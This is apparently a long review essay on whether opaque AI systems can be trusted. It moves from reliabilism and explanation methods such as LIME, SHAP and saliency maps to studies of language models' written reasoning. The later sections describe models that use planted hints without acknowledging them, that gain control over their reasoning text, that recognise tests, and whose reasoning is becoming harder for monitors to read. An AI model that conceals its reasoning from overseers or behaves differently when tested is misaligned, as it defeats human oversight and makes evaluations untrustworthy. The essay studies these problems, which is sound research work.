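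A shorter record may be enough if people can check individual results independently. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, discuss using neural networks to turn sparse, noisy radio data into images of black holes. They argue that astronomers should trust such networks only where other methods provide independent checks, and that the networks then need little explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* defends a similar rule for medicine, under which a doctor may use an opaque system if she can confirm its diagnosis herself, as a writer does with a spelling checker's suggestions. A system's record hardly matters where a computer can check each output by formal proof. Surgery can't be checked in advance like this, because nobody can confirm that an operation has succeeded before it takes place.

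### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, the philosopher who defined opacity, has argued that reliabilists pay too much attention to how often a system errs and too little to how serious its errors are. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates the objection with a face-recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects but then places an innocent person at a crime scene. The error barely changes the program's success rate, but according to Humphreys, it may be serious enough that people should no longer regard the program as reliable.

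Durán's real example is Ariane 5, a rocket that destroyed itself after about 37 seconds of flight. Its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4. The software tried to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one, and the number was too large to fit. The software had a good record, but only on Ariane 4. The failure is an odd example of a rare error, since the same software would have failed on every rocket that flew as Ariane 5 did.

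Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a serious problem, but his reply depends on what caused the error. It may have been a random fault, which he calls epistemic bad luck. Running the program again under similar conditions can test this. If the same error returns, it is probably systematic. The test is less useful for neural networks, because many of them always give the same output for the same input. A second run would repeat almost any mistake, including one that affects only a single photograph.

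If the conditions have changed, Durán recommends suspending trust rather than abandoning it. A face-recognition program that fails when people wear surgical masks may still be reliable for uncovered faces, and border guards can return to it once the masks come off or engineers have adapted it. If people have relied on the wrong indicator from the start, they must give it up when a better one becomes available, even if this undermines their belief in the output. Someone who trusted the "criminal" face classifier because it measured faces accurately would have to take account of social and psychological theories about the causes of crime.

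Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant indicator. NarxCare, a system that warns American doctors about possible drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient because prescriptions for her pets were under her name. Durán wants doctors and researchers to investigate such cases, and he lets their judgment override the other indicators. He concedes that people then have to do some of the justifying themselves.

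These rules help people respond to an error they have discovered, but a patient wants to know the risk beforehand. Reliabilists can answer much of Humphreys's objection by setting separate limits for errors of different severity. A hospital might tolerate a slightly wrong dose in 1 case in 100 but a fatal one in no more than 1 in 10,000. But it would need around 30,000 results without a fatal dose to show that dose-AI met the stricter limit. Withdrawing trust after any serious error, whatever the record, would be too strict because, as Durán says, it comes close to demanding certainty, a standard the human surgeon could not meet either.

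### An average over which patients?

The AI surgeon's 90 per cent cure rate in Hinton's example is an average, and it could be very different at a hospital with a different mix of easy and hard cases. For example, the AI might cure 95 per cent of easy cases and 70 per cent of hard ones, while the human surgeon cures 80 per cent of both.

| Patients | AI surgeon | Human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90% | 80% |
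| 20% easy, 80% hard | 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75% | 80% |

The AI surgeon has the better average as long as more than 40 per cent of cases are easy. A specialist hospital that receives mostly hard cases could adopt it because of its accurate 90 per cent score and cure fewer people. Even at the first hospital, a patient with a hard case should choose the human. If the staff could tell the cases apart, they could send the easy ones to the AI and the hard ones to the human, and cure 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 per cent.

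Baeza-Yates recommends much the same division, based on how complex the cancer is and how closely the patient resembles those in the training data. He admits that patients would struggle to follow this advice. Developers rarely publish how errors vary with difficulty, and a manufacturer may say that its training data are private. He also sees a drawback in giving all the easy cases to the AI. Human surgeons have to practise on easy cases before they can handle hard ones, and the AI needs skilled humans to learn from.

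The AI researcher Kate Crawford asked who the other 10 per cent of patients are. In her reply to Hinton, quoted in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, she supposed that the developers had trained the AI surgeon on data containing too many white men. The failures might then fall mostly on other patients, and the average would not show this.

Philosophers call the choice of group the reference class problem. A woman of 82 with a rare tumour belongs to the class of all cancer patients, the class of women over 80 and the class of people with that tumour, and the surgeon may have a different cure rate for each. The rates for the narrower classes are more relevant to her prospects, but they are based on fewer cases. If dose-AI has 30,000 clean results and only 300 of them involve women over 80, the hospital can claim an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for its patients as a whole, but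 only about 1 in 100 for women over 80. Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that reliabilists need a method for choosing the range of cases over which to measure reliability, and the 3/n rule does not provide one.

Durán reports that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, made recommendations that suited American patients, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of them matched or nearly matched the local doctors' judgment. He concludes that a system can be reliable in one place but not in another. This evidence is limited, because a recommendation can differ from local doctors' judgment and still be right, and journalists found that IBM had exaggerated the system's abilities. Still, a Danish hospital would have been unwise to rely on the American record alone.

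### Who has to check?

Few patients or doctors can run thousands of tests and break down the results by age and tumour. Schmidt and Blatt think computational reliabilism needs a fuller account of the people who use a system and the people who assess it. They develop their argument using KIARA, a research project building a robot to help emergency services explore places that may contain radioactive material.

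The robot's screen may show the label "door, 100%". A developer who knows the software's limits will treat this as a confidence score, while an inexperienced user may conclude that there is certainly a door. The same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. Schmidt and Blatt hold that the whole process has to be reliable, including the user's interpretation. The robot's radiation map, for instance, detects radiation from solid objects. A police officer who does not know this might misread the map in a contaminated laboratory, even if it was working as its developers intended.

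They also argue that the required success rate should rise with the stakes. They borrow an example about a man who drives past a crowded bank on Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. If depositing his cheque late would only mean a small fine, his memory is good enough. If a late deposit would be disastrous, he should check the opening hours. Philosophers disagree about whether the higher stakes affect what he knows or only what he should do, but he needs more evidence either way. By the same reasoning, a success rate that is acceptable for film recommendations could be far too low for a map of radiation.

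Since most users cannot gather this evidence, Schmidt and Blatt assign the task to certifiers, independent institutions that assess systems against recognized standards. Certifiers would test the system and check whether its users had learned its limits. Developers would have to give certifiers a "construction model", which describes the main components, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Without it, certifiers would not know what kinds of error to look for. So computational reliabilism still requires some transparency, although it can limit disclosure to a small group of experts. The police officer would then rely on the certifiers' record as well as the robot's, and Schmidt and Blatt think this is reasonable only where people are free to scrutinize the certifiers and expose misconduct.

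### From believing a result to acting on it

A doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's prediction and still not know how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Given the same warning, one doctor might prescribe antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics could have side effects. Both could accept that the prediction is reliable and say they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore regard reliable results as necessary but not sufficient for a decision about treatment.

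Smart and colleagues make the stronger claim that accuracy alone cannot justify decisions that can seriously harm someone. They agree that people can be justified in believing an opaque model's outputs, and they think many demands for explanation are therefore misplaced. But a court that keeps someone in prison also needs a moral justification. The prisoner must be able to challenge the decision and have it overturned, and someone must be accountable for it. A prisoner with a high risk score cannot tell the model that his circumstances have changed. His score may accurately reflect the rearrest rate among 10,000 similar prisoners, but it does not explain why he would offend again.

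Their remedy is to surround the model with human procedures, a moral "wrapper", that let people contest its outputs and hold its designers and users responsible. These procedures need not include an explanation of the network's computation. Kathryn could have contested her NarxCare score by showing that some of the prescriptions were for her pets, but she would first have had to find out that the system was counting them.

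## Do explanations of a neural network's predictions describe what the network does?

An explanation could have shown Kathryn that NarxCare was counting her pets' prescriptions, but only if it was faithful, meaning that it described what the system had computed. Anyone can read a scorecard directly, but to explain a neural network, developers usually use post-hoc methods, which are applied after the network has been trained. Researchers have spent about a decade testing whether these methods describe what the network does or only produce plausible explanations.

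### Four ways to explain a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only a network's inputs and outputs. To explain why a bank's network refused an applicant, LIME makes many altered copies of her application, records the network's score for each, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple formula to these scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. In symbols, it looks for the formula g that minimizes

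L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, L measures how far g's scores are from f's, π gives nearby copies more weight, and Ω penalizes complexity. The weights in the finished formula are the explanation.

The formula only has to match the network for applications similar to hers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail even there, because no weighted sum will fit a network whose score is sharply nonlinear across those applications. The units used also limit what an explanation can describe. For images, LIME greys out patches of the picture, and no list of patches can explain a network that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint.

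Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the network's inputs, and the payoff is the difference they make to its score. Suppose the network puts the applicant's risk of default at 0.8. The score is 0.2 with no inputs known, 0.5 with only her income and 0.3 with only her debts. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score.

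| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

SHAP attributes 0.4 of the 0.6 rise to income and 0.2 to debt. Alone, low income would have added only 0.3 and high debt only 0.1. The remaining 0.2 arises because the two together raise the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits it equally between them. Someone who sees only the final figures cannot tell that there was a combined effect.

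With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing the score into separate contributions that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the score, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

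The proof does not specify how to calculate v(S). A network cannot process an application with the debts left blank, so SHAP fills in other people's debts and averages the resulting scores. Those people could be all applicants, or only applicants with the same income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two choices give the same result only when the inputs are independent.

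The difference can be large. Suppose a network reads only income, in a town where a person's postcode reveals her income exactly. The average score is 0.2 and the applicant's is 0.8. If SHAP fills in missing inputs from all applicants, it attributes the whole 0.6 difference to income and none to postcode. If it fills them in from applicants who match on the known inputs, it attributes 0.3 to each, because knowing her postcode is as good as knowing her income. An auditor looking for discrimination by postcode could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network, depending on which method was used.

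For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for a label such as "bird". Several methods modify this. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients at steps between a blank image and the real one, and Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map.

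A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as "the bank would have accepted you if your debts had been 2,000 dollars lower". Ideally it is the smallest change that would do so, although software usually searches by trial and error and may miss it. The bank can verify a counterfactual by running the altered application through the network, but this shows only that the network gives different answers in those two cases. Another change, perhaps to the applicant's postcode, might also have led to acceptance.

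### Maps that outlast the network

A saliency map that traces the outline of a bird looks like evidence that the network recognized the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the network had learned was left, and checked whether the maps changed. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. They then compared the maps from this network, which could only guess at new images, with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

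When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers, maps made from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM produced almost the same map however many layers they randomized. An edge detector, which traces outlines without any training, produced very similar pictures. With Integrated Gradients, the bird in the image was still visible after several layers were random, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original. A person looking at the map could easily have missed this change.

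*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes such tests depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a map may highlight that object whichever network it comes from. The new tests therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to identify the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation now passed, along with plain gradients. So a method that fails the 2018 tests may still depend on the network in other tasks, but this gives an engineer little reason to rely on it when debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs.

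### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

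Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. For a network trained to predict COMPAS risk levels from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods' scores for individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

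Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a model might add up weighted inputs, with a weight of 1.0 on income, and score an applicant whose income of 0.4 is exactly average. The gradient for income is 1.0, because a higher income would raise her score. The SHAP value is 1.0 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0, because her income does not set her apart from the average applicant. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices about what to measure and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would help a data scientist, but an applicant who receives only one figure would not know that the other existed.

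### Removing what the explanation highlights

If a saliency map shows what a network used, removing the highlighted parts of the input should change the output. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods this way on a network that classifies breast scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They removed the most highlighted patches first and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. A lower score in the table means confidence fell faster, so the map was more faithful.

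| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches blocked inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

When Poolpol and colleagues painted patches of the scans black, even the best explanation methods hardly did better than removing patches at random. This was probably because the painted scans looked unlike anything in the training data, so the network lost confidence whichever patches were painted. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, so that they never entered the computation, the differences between the methods were clear. In one malignant example, most methods highlighted the lesion but their scores differed greatly, so a doctor could not have identified the most faithful method by eye. The network classified only 57 per cent of the test scans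 correctly, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate network.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP by altering 116 of a model's internal features, rather than its inputs, and comparing the effects with the SHAP values. The SHAP values had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with how much a feature mattered, and no significant correlation with whether it pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

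Developers also cannot count on larger networks to solve the problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scored explanation maps by whether they highlighted the right part of the image, and found that larger models did not consistently score better. This is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a network may rely on the background, in which case a faithful map would score poorly.

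An explanation can also be exactly right about one case and reveal nothing about any other. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases. The paper proves that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if we know only that the model's score changes smoothly, and that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. These explanations become informative once there is a limit on how complicated the model can be.

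For instance, the applicant's risk might be 0.8 and fall at a rate of 0.1 per 1,000 dollars of debt repaid. If nothing limits how fast that rate can change, the network could return almost any score after she repays a single dollar. If the rate can change by at most 0.01 for each 1,000 dollars repaid, her risk must lie between 0.695 and 0.705 after she repays 1,000 dollars, and between 0.175 and 0.425 after she repays 5,000. A bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by also stating how fast the rate can change. But Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful explanations of this kind exist for every case only if the model is already simple, which would mean that post-hoc methods work worst on complex networks, where explanations are most needed.

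### Can consistency stand in for a correct answer?

Researchers need such indirect tests because, for most real networks, they have no correct explanation to compare against. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem and propose looking for consistency instead, using two criteria.

Explanation method robustness (EMR) applies to a single method. The method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Explanatory robustness (ER) applies to several methods that share a goal, such as explaining one decision. They should agree about the same case, and their explanations should differ when the cases are clearly different. The agreement halves of the two criteria are:

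EMR: if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

ER: d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε

Here z is an input together with its output, X and Y are two explanation methods, and d and d′ measure how far apart two explanations or two cases are. The function φ converts one method's explanations into the other's format, for example by turning SHAP values into a heatmap. Someone has to choose the thresholds ε and δ for each use. Schuster and Boge apply both criteria to whole networks as well as single cases.

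They would first check each method for EMR and then compare the methods that pass. The order matters because three methods that all trace outlines would agree about every bird, whatever the network had learned. Several known failures fall under EMR or ER. In one experiment, researchers added a constant to the input images. This changed some of the saliency maps but not the network's predictions, so the methods that produced those maps failed EMR. Guided backpropagation also failed EMR because it produced the same map for a trained network and a random one. LIME and SHAP fail ER whenever they disagree about a decision.

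Schuster and Boge regard the criteria as necessary for a trustworthy explanation but not sufficient, since consistent explanations can all be wrong. The criteria may not be necessary either. If a network processes two nearly identical applicants very differently but refuses both, a faithful method should explain the refusals differently, and it would then fail EMR. Similarly, the gradient of 1.0 and the SHAP value of 0 for the applicant with an average income would violate ER, unless the two methods count as having different goals. The criteria are more convincing as warning signs. Schuster and Boge say that nobody has yet measured how well meeting the criteria predicts a correct explanation.

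### Explaining the network or explaining the world?

Scientists often want more than a description of the network. A researcher who trains a network to detect a disease may hope that explaining its predictions will reveal something about the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it won't necessarily do so, even if the network is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Researchers test reliability by comparing the network's outputs with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither test compares the way the network works to the way the disease works.

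Saliency maps for a set of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The maps were faithful, since the networks did use these markers. When researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers helped distinguish those sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

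Testing at more hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at one of them. Oh and Jin suggest that the way patients lie or stand for the X-ray might correlate with the diagnosis at every hospital where anyone can test. A network that read posture would then have the same test results as one that read the lungs. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find or create a setting where posture doesn't vary with the diagnosis, such as a ward that X-rays every patient in the same position, and they would need some medical knowledge to think of this.

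A model may predict a process correctly in every possible case and still work differently from it. For example, one program might add up the first n odd numbers while another multiplies n by itself, and both would give the same answer for every n. If the second program were used to predict the first, a faithful explanation of the second would not mention odd numbers.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, across 24 real-world datasets. In 35.4 per cent of them, the two models' SHAP rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The disagreement was greatest between different types of model. In one case, two models rated the same defendant high-risk, but SHAP gave the most weight to prior convictions in the model built from decision trees and to age in the linear model. Both explanations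 may be faithful, because the models may have reached the same prediction in different ways, but they cannot both identify the main reason why this defendant might offend again.

Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, which scientists then have to test by other means. Similarly, "debts too high" may accurately explain why the bank's network refused someone without showing that her debts make her more likely to default.

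### The case for approximate explanations

Critics of post-hoc methods often treat any mismatch between an explanation and the network as a defect, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead. Defenders reply that science relies on useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet engineers use it to predict pressure. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that such a representation can be "true enough" for its purpose, and Will Fleisher has defended explainable AI on similar grounds. On this view, LIME's weighted sum is an idealized model of the network, and it is useful because it leaves out most of the network. Oh and Jin accept that an idealization can be false and still valuable, but they deny that this turns an account of a network into an account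 of the world.

The comparison with physics also shows that people using an approximate explanation need to know where it fails. Engineers know that the gas law fails at high pressures, so they don't use it there. LIME's users can check its formula by comparing its scores with the network's on the altered copies. If the scores differ by 0.02 on average, a bank could reasonably give the applicant the formula and state the range of incomes and debts over which it holds. If they differ by 0.3, the formula is a bad description of the network.

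Whether a simplified explanation is acceptable also depends on its purpose. An explanation that omits a dozen minor influences can still tell an applicant what to change. But if it attributes the decision to her debts when the network's output depended on her postcode, it would lead her to repay a loan without improving her chances, and calling the explanation an idealization would not justify that error.

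### What does faithfulness add to a known error rate?

An explanation may show what a classifier's error rate depends on, though it will not give a better estimate of a rate that is already known. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified about 94 per cent of held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. If the word disappeared and the classifier could only guess at those posts, its accuracy would fall to about 83 per cent. Testing it on more posts from the same source would still have given an accuracy of about 94 per cent, because those posts would have contained the same words.

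The maps of the X-ray networks likewise helped to explain why the networks did well on the original images but not at new hospitals. But someone also had to know that a side marker is not a sign of infection, and the swapping experiment had to confirm that the markers drove the output. An unfaithful map that highlighted the lungs would have done harm by reassuring doctors that the network was reading signs of disease. Developers can also produce reassuring explanations on purpose.

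Whether an explanation is faithful matters less when the conditions of use are stable or people can check the outputs. Suppose a hospital's network uses patients' posture to predict a disease. If posture predicts the disease equally well everywhere the hospital uses the network, its error rate will stay the same, and a doctor who only wants correct diagnoses doesn't need to know about the shortcut. Doboszewski and Elder see little need for explanations in black hole imaging because astronomers can check the outputs.

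A bank is in a worse position, because its measured error rate leaves out everyone it refused. Even if the error rate were accurate, a refused applicant could not tell from it whether the bank had made a mistake in her case. If the network refused her because of a debt she has already repaid, she could use a faithful explanation to find the entry that needs correcting.

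## Can large language models be trusted to explain themselves?

If the bank used a large language model, the woman it refused could ask the model why. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The model would give her a fluent answer, perhaps about her debts, but it would produce that answer the same way it produces any other text, so the fluency is not evidence that the answer is faithful to how the model made its decision.

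Two other sources may reveal more. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can also analyse the network's internal activity while it works.

Written reasoning has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards, because the model processes its earlier words as it writes later ones. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, it may write that the third side is 13 and then use that 13 to reach 30. But the text can also differ from the computation that produces the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write 16 for the third side and later add 13 without comment, even though the written steps would give 33.

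Barez and colleagues count written reasoning as a faithful explanation only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on those steps and not on some unstated factor, and the text includes every important cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound. This last condition is odd, as they partly acknowledge, because a faithful account of unsound reasoning would include its flaws.

### Planting a hint

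Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could change a model's answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. She then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, she concludes that the hint influenced it and checks whether it acknowledges the professor's opinion in its reasoning.

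Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how often models' written reasoning mentions hints that they used to answer a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models with rewards for giving wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints, but in most versions of the experiment their reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

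Those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and some from late 2025 and early 2026. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7 per cent). The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and bigger models were not consistently more faithful. The rate also depended heavily on the content of the hint.

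| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% |
| A hidden answer key listed it | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained it without authorization | 79.4% |

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's. Chua and Evans (2025) had found an intermediate rate of 59 per cent in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Young thinks the gap from Anthropic's figure probably reflects more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous standard for what counts as acknowledgment. The standard matters a lot, since the rate rose to 94.8 per cent when Young classified the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts by a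 second method. A developer's claim of "95 per cent faithful reasoning" would therefore tell customers very little unless it also described the hints and how acknowledgment was judged.

In ordinary use, a model is more likely to pick up a bias from documents than from a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions where the user's views might influence the answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model was given a plain summary of those views or had to infer them from material such as emails. This information came in the user's message or through a software tool. Among answers that followed the user's views, they counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user.

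All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference, or when it came through a tool rather than a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. This is a problem for the bank, because a model that assessed loans would get most of its information from documents and databases.

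The applicant might not see the reasoning. Young searched for keywords connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young's suggestion that models suppress the information seems too strong, because the prompt asked them to select one option and a short answer leaves little room for explanation. But someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgments of the hints.

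### When is written reasoning informative?

Hint tests can overstate how unfaithful a model's reasoning is, as other researchers cited by Barez and colleagues have warned. A model wavering between answers B and C might have switched without the hint, in which case reasoning that left the hint out would be faithful. Barez and colleagues still consider the remaining failures dangerous, partly because so many people rely on the written reasoning. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought base a central claim on the reasoning being a true account of what the model did. Among the 35 medical papers, 14 do so.

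Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard benchmarks by comparing a model's answers to opposite questions. A model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did this less, but still did it.

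Defenders of written reasoning reply that a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, so it is unsurprising that the text leaves the hint out. But if a model cannot do a long calculation without writing out the steps, the steps have to appear. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. This is a good argument for reading the reasoning of a model that might be planning something complicated and harmful. It helps the refused applicant much less, because a prejudice against her postcode requires no written steps and so the text could omit it.

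The argument also depends on models continuing to need written reasoning. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied how training affects a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and its ability to control what its written reasoning contains (controllability).

They found that the first improves as a model gets better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, which is lower for better models:

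perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and N is the number of words. A model that always gave that word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable in general. The loss of visible reasoning therefore looks like a side effect of improving models, and developers could not easily avoid it without giving up some capability. Some changes to the network's design also reduce visible reasoning.

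Earlier evidence on how well models can control their written reasoning was more encouraging. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control, and had even less after more of the training that follows basic text prediction. Wang and colleagues now find that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. The findings may concern different kinds of training, but nobody can now assume that more training will keep control low.

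*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that if developers reward a model for final answers that look good, they may also change its reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both. The reasoning could then read well without describing how the model reached its decision.

Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, and neither directly shows how often a person reading the text would miss something important. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through written reasoning as the models become more intelligent. Evidence from outside the companies supports this expectation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models before release for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some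 faster than the institute had expected.

### Tests that look like tests

A reliabilist might say that if the model's account of itself is doubtful, the bank can ignore it and rely on the model's test results, as a hospital would with a system for calculating doses. But test results predict how a system will behave in use only if it behaves the same way in testing, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that recent models often consider that they are being tested.

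Suppose the bank tests a language model on 300 loan files and never finds it treating ethnicity as a reason for refusal. By the 3/n rule, the bank could be 95 per cent confident that the model does this in no more than about 1 per cent of cases. But if the model recognized 270 of the files as tests, and behaves differently when it recognizes a test, only the other 30 results would be evidence of how it treats real applicants, and the limit would rise to about 10 per cent. If it recognized every file as a test, the bank would have no direct evidence of how it treats real applicants. Running 30,000 more tests of the same kind would not help, because they would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when tested.

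A model can consider that it is being tested and still act exactly as it would with a customer, in which case all 300 results count. But the test results look the same whether or not the thought changed the model's behaviour. Gema and colleagues tried to check for this in their own experiment by flagging reasoning that mentioned a possible test. Flagged cases made up less than 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of their 15 models, and at most 14.1 per cent for the others. Leaving these cases out hardly changed the differences they had found between messages and tools. This supports their results, but the check can only catch suspicions that the model writes down, and the same experiment shows how often models fail to mention an influence.

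Results from real use are better evidence, and the bank could collect them by auditing a sample of actual decisions. But by then the model would already have refused some people. It would be very useful to have a way to examine the model itself before release, without relying on its behaviour or what it says about itself.

### Reading the network from inside

Individual units in a neural network are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many units, which researchers call a feature. For example, two units could represent three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the two values together identify it, but the first unit responds to all three.

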